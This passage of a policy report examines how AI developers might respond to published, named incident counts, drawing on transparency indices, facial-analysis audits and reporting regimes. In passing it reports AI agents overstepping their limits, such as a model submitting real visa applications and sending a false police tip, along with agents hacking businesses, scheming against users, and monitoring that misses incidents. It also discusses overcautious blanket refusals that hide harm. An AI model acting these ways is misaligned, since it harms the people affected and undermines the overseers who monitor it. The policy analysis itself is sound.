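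| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from companies that agreed to take part |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Companies' reports, or the researchers' own search where a company sent none |

The first two editions used the same questions, and the average score rose by 21 points in seven months. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Amazon rose from 12, the lowest score in the first edition, to 41, and AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75.

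Much of the gain came from companies disclosing information in the second edition that they had not made public before, on an average of 16.6 questions each. If each of those answers earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the first edition's 37. This suggests that companies will publish more when someone asks them specific questions and publishes the answers under their names. They may have been responding to the request more than to embarrassment over their first scores, but the change of method makes it impossible to separate the two.

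The change in who took part also raised the average. The researchers approached 19 developers for the second edition and scored only the 14 that agreed. Developers that expected low scores had good reason to decline.

By December 2025 the average had fallen back to 40. The researchers had revised the questions, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and scored some companies that had not cooperated, so the 18-point fall does not mean that the typical developer became that much more secretive. Some companies still dropped much further than others. Meta had the highest score in 2023, at 54, and reached 60 in 2024, but fell to 31 in 2025 after its priorities changed, even though the scores were published by name. IBM rose from 64 to 95 despite the revised questions, so high scores were still possible.

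A company can raise its index score by publishing a document, without making any model safer. Disclosure also improves a company's score on the index, whereas each problem it discloses makes it look worse in an incident count. A good response to the index is therefore weak evidence that a company would respond well to an incident count.

The scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, were in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

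## How AI developers would respond to published incident counts

Any forecast of how developers would respond has to rely on evidence from hospitals, mines and carmakers, and from the few times someone has published AI companies' failures by name, because there are no official counts to study. The most useful of the AI cases involves software that analyses faces.

### Facial analysis companies named for their errors

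The 2018 audit Gender Shades tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It gave error rates for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on other people. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

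The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so their software may have been worse all along. Amazon's later results are stronger evidence that naming had an effect. After the second audit named Amazon, it also released a new version. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reported a test of the software on photographs of 80 celebrities, in which Amazon's accuracy differed by only half a percentage point between the groups it served best and worst. Clarifai, which no audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs, so easy photographs alone can't explain Amazon's result.

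The improvement was narrow, though. The same products also estimate people's ages, which the earlier audits had not tested, and Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points on that task. Raji's team suggest that audits may push companies to fix only what auditors publish.

These companies also had little control over the figures, because the researchers chose the photographs and ran the tests. AI developers would supply much of the data for an incident count, so they could lower the count in the ways hospitals have.

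### The same responses at an AI developer

The likelihoods in this table are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Response | Earlier example | Counterpart at an AI developer | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer work | Fewer violations at mines | Fixing the model or its safeguards | Good for harms that are easy to trace and fix |
| Selection | Refusing high-risk heart patients | Refusing or withdrawing risky uses | High, because it is cheap |
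| Recording | "Correcting" ambulance response times | Classing an event as misuse, user error or the deployer's fault | High where definitions leave room |
| Detection | Scanning less for blood clots | Monitoring less | Low for cuts, higher for slow expansion |
| Reporting | Leaving out events that the rules cover | Reading the reporting threshold narrowly | High for events outsiders cannot see |

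A surgeon turns patients away one at a time, but a developer can make a model refuse a whole category of requests from every user at once. Refusing to help someone build a weapon is plainly prudent, but refusing questions about medicines is harder to judge. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about doses, and its answers save 200 of them from serious harm but cause serious harm to ten others. If the developer makes the chatbot refuse these questions, its incident count falls from ten to zero, but 190 more people are seriously harmed overall. The 200 people it would have saved don't appear in an AI incident count, because no AI system gave them bad advice.

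Developers already have to decide whether to serve teenagers. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. Restricting it may be the right decision, but it would lower OpenAI's incident count even if the teenagers moved to a more dangerous chatbot.

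Developers could easily dispute whether an incident should be counted, because someone has to decide whether an AI system caused the harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists this decision as one of six filters that an event must pass before it reaches a public database. A developer may say that the user broke its rules, or that the company deploying the model set it up badly, and will often be right. Federal guidance from October 2026 makes a similar distinction. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, but not cases in which an attacker directed the agent (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The distinction is sensible, but the developer may be the only one with the logs that show which happened.

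*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how carmakers exploited unclear NHTSA rules on defect documents. They denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the fault it had disputed.

Developers would also have to decide how many incidents to count for a single event. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. That could count as one incident or 20, and a developer worried about its total would presumably report one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures among the unsettled questions.

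Monitoring gives developers even more room to keep their published counts low. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the test and training runs behind two of the incidents it reported. If such incidents were spread evenly, full coverage would have found five times as many. *Deviant Machines* treats the disclosed cases as an undercount. Developers probably wouldn't switch off the monitors they already have, since they need them to catch criminals and fix their products. More plausibly, they would be slow to extend them.

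Some incidents would still come to light if developers monitored less. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But outsiders see only part of what happens. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects apparent cases of AI systems scheming against their users from posts on the social network X, and concludes that nobody can work out the true rate without developers' internal monitoring data. Wei and Heim add that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave less for investigators to find.

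The best evidence that companies read reporting rules narrowly comes from data breaches. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws, and a 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim summarize, found that companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The study also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1%. Mandatory reporting therefore seems to have made people safer, even though companies read the rules narrowly.

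AI companies report little when the law leaves the choice largely to them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that companies must make to the American stock market regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This suggests that companies disclose the harms that could cost them money. It does not show concealment, since the filings have to cover only what matters to investors.

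### A misleading comparison of two developers

An invented example shows what these responses could do to a published table.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Serious harms per 10 million conversations | 1 | 4 |
| Serious harms | 100 | 40 |
| Share of harms reported | 50% | 25% |
| Published count | 50 | 10 |

Developer A publishes five times as many harms as Developer B, although it causes only a quarter as many per conversation. Dividing the published counts by conversations gives 0.5 harms per 10 million for A and 1 for B, which ranks them correctly but makes B look only twice as dangerous. If B reported four of its 40 harms instead of ten, its published rate would fall to 0.4 and it would look safer than A.

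Serious AI incidents will probably be rare enough that chance will also affect how developers compare. Suppose two developers with the same number of conversations publish four and nine incidents. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 for the first developer's underlying average and about 4 to 17 for the second's. Two equally safe developers with 13 incidents between them would have a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. News reports could still accurately state that one developer had more than twice as many incidents as the other.

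The real uncertainty may be larger, because AI harms are often not independent. One faulty update can harm many people in the same week. A developer whose count falls from nine to four the next year may have become safer or may just have avoided a bad update.

### The case for naming developers

Allmendinger's team argue that publishing failures gives companies a reason to reduce them, citing the face software audits and the American mines whose safety records had to appear in financial reports. The AI Incident Database gives a different reason for a public record: companies repeat each other's mistakes when nobody keeps a collective memory of them. That argument supports publishing what went wrong, but it doesn't require publishing a total for each company.

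Naming developers could matter more in AI than naming providers does in health care because so few companies build the most capable models. Readers can remember five or six names, and without naming, a large developer may feel little pressure from its rivals. The states suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. If so, the company might worry more about embarrassment in front of regulators, investors and the engineers it wants to hire than about losing a few customers.

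Some customers can also switch more easily than patients can. A business that builds its product on one developer's model can often move to another, whereas most doctors around Madison, Wisconsin, worked with only one hospital. Large buyers could have staff read the incident data, although New York's health insurers had analysts too, and their patients were no more likely to go to the safest hospitals. Buyers may care more about price and performance than about harm to other people.

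Outsiders can check developers in ways they could not check hospitals. Users post what chatbots tell them, journalists investigate, and courts can demand documents. *Deviant Machines* describes a dataset that the research group Transluce built from public traces of AI agents' activity. The dataset moved the date of the earliest known activity from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Watchdogs also check whether developers keep their promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. A developer that left a well-known incident out of an official count would risk looking dishonest as well as unsafe.

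Publicity may also lead other developers to look harder for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face hack, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This resembles the effect of OSHA's press releases on neighbouring workplaces. However, the other developers learned what to look for from the description of a particular failure, which a total would not have given them.

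### The case against naming developers

The most immediate problem is litigation. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. They also accused the company of creating rogue agents that hacked other businesses. OpenAI says it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

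Failing to disclose incidents also carries legal risk. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also accuse the company of failing to adequately disclose risks it knew about. A developer's lawyers may therefore recommend disclosing only the incidents that are likely to come out anyway. Incidents that only the developer can see would then be the most likely to stay hidden.

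Disclosing incidents has brought trouble for at least one developer. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications and about a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not detect the tip until late September, and the police criticized the delay. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the administration took a more active stance after the disclosures, and that the White House told all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. A rival that had kept quiet about similar incidents would have escaped the criticism, although it would now face the same demand.

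There is also no agreed measure of exposure. Conversations are a reasonable unit for a chatbot but a poor one for an agent that works alone for hours and may send a thousand messages to other computers. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe and a company that runs agents all day. Each measure would favour a different developer, and each developer would probably argue for the one that suited it.

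Developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download create a harder problem, because they cannot see what people do with the copies. Such a developer could honestly publish a count close to zero, while one that runs its models on its own computers and monitors them well would publish many incidents. Similarly, carmakers with automatic crash data reported more crashes than those without it. The missing harms could be serious. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They call for incident reporting that does not depend on the developer.

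Finally, naming developers could lead them to report fewer near misses to regulators. These reports are valuable because near misses are far more common than serious harm, as England's hospital reports showed. American law generally does not require developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Outsiders will therefore learn of many near misses only if developers choose to share them.

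Wei and Heim argue that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect punishment stop volunteering information. Their main example is the American system for reporting aviation near misses, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects the reports and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a European aviation rule under which reporting is compulsory but names are removed, and suggests a similar approach for AI.

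The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* also opposes including near misses in formal incident reports. The forum wants precise, fairly narrow reporting rules, with lesser events shared voluntarily. It warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to further obligations. Its members are the developers that would be named, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the evidence from aviation supports them on this point.

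However, confidentiality does not guarantee candour. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined NASA's near-miss reporting system for railroads, which was modelled on its aviation system. They doubt that AI developers would readily join such a system either, because competition already makes developers reluctant to share technical information.

### How the design of a count would change behaviour

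Most recent proposals focus on getting reports to governments, and more on protecting the developers that report than on publishing their totals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 study that preceded the state's law, recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which concerns India, proposes protecting the identities of organizations that report. A government that still wanted to publish names would have several choices to make, each rewarding different behaviour.

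If developers had to publish the number of conversations, users or hours of agent activity beside their incidents, they would no longer look worse just because their products were used more. They would also have a reason to inflate those usage figures, for instance by counting short automated exchanges as conversations. Publishing separate rates for medical questions, coding agents and other uses would reduce that incentive, as well as the incentive to abandon difficult uses, but each rate would be noisier because it would be based on fewer incidents.

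*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes checking companies' reports against independent databases. An auditor could use the overlap to estimate how many harms a company's reports omit. Suppose Developer B reports ten serious harms, and the auditor independently finds eight in court records and user complaints. If two of those eight also appear in B's reports, B seems to be reporting about a quarter of its harms, so its true total is probably near 40.

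With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It would also tend to overstate the share of harms that B reports, because a developer is more likely to report harms that outsiders already know about. Even so, audits would make underreporting riskier, and publishing the estimated share would give developers credit for reporting fully. Very high reporting is possible in some fields. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the American aviation regulator's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

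A fine for failing to report an incident works only if hiding the incident costs the developer more, on average, than reporting it. Suppose reporting would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. If discovery brings the same $10 million cost plus a fine, the fine must exceed $90 million to make reporting cheaper. If better auditing raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine just over $10 million would be enough. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations is too small in either case.

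Penalties can also discourage monitoring, since a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes countering this partly by specifying what data developers must preserve. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests taking payments from developers in advance and returning them gradually to those that report in good faith. This would reward regular reporting instead of only punishing omissions that someone discovers, but the government would still have to judge which developers were reporting in good faith.

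**Publishing corrective action.** A public entry could state when an incident began, when the developer found it, when it told the people affected and what it changed. This would reward developers for detecting incidents quickly and repairing them properly. A developer that monitors poorly would still benefit from never finding an incident, and some developers would announce cosmetic fixes. GovAI recommends that regulators follow up to make sure developers carry out their plans and share the lessons with others. Inspectors who tested the repaired systems themselves would make the entries harder to manipulate, as they did in mines.

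A government could name developers only for incidents involving deaths, serious injuries or major security breaches, and keep near misses confidential. Severe events are harder to hide, and confidentiality would protect many of the reports most useful for learning. New York's angioplasty rules did the opposite, taking the most dangerous cases out of public view. Developers would have reason to dispute how severe a borderline incident was or whether their system caused it. It may take years of litigation, for example, to settle whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

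Published counts would depend heavily on which incidents the government decides to include. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face hack, although California did not count it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, warns that even the European rules may not cover future incidents of this kind. GovAI proposes making near misses reportable, including those during training and testing. *Deviant Machines* recommends counting the cases that safeguards contained as well as those in which they failed. Counting both would distinguish a developer that stopped 90 of 100 dangerous actions from one that stopped none of ten, although each had ten failures.

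Publishing those contained cases in a table that names developers would discourage developers from looking for them. A confidential channel would avoid this, but developers might use it for events that should be reported publicly, as some Massachusetts providers reportedly did with their two agencies. The regulator would need access to both sets of reports to catch this. Because there would be few severe incidents, it could publish an account of each one that names the developer, as the workplace regulator did with large fines, without ranking developers by their totals.
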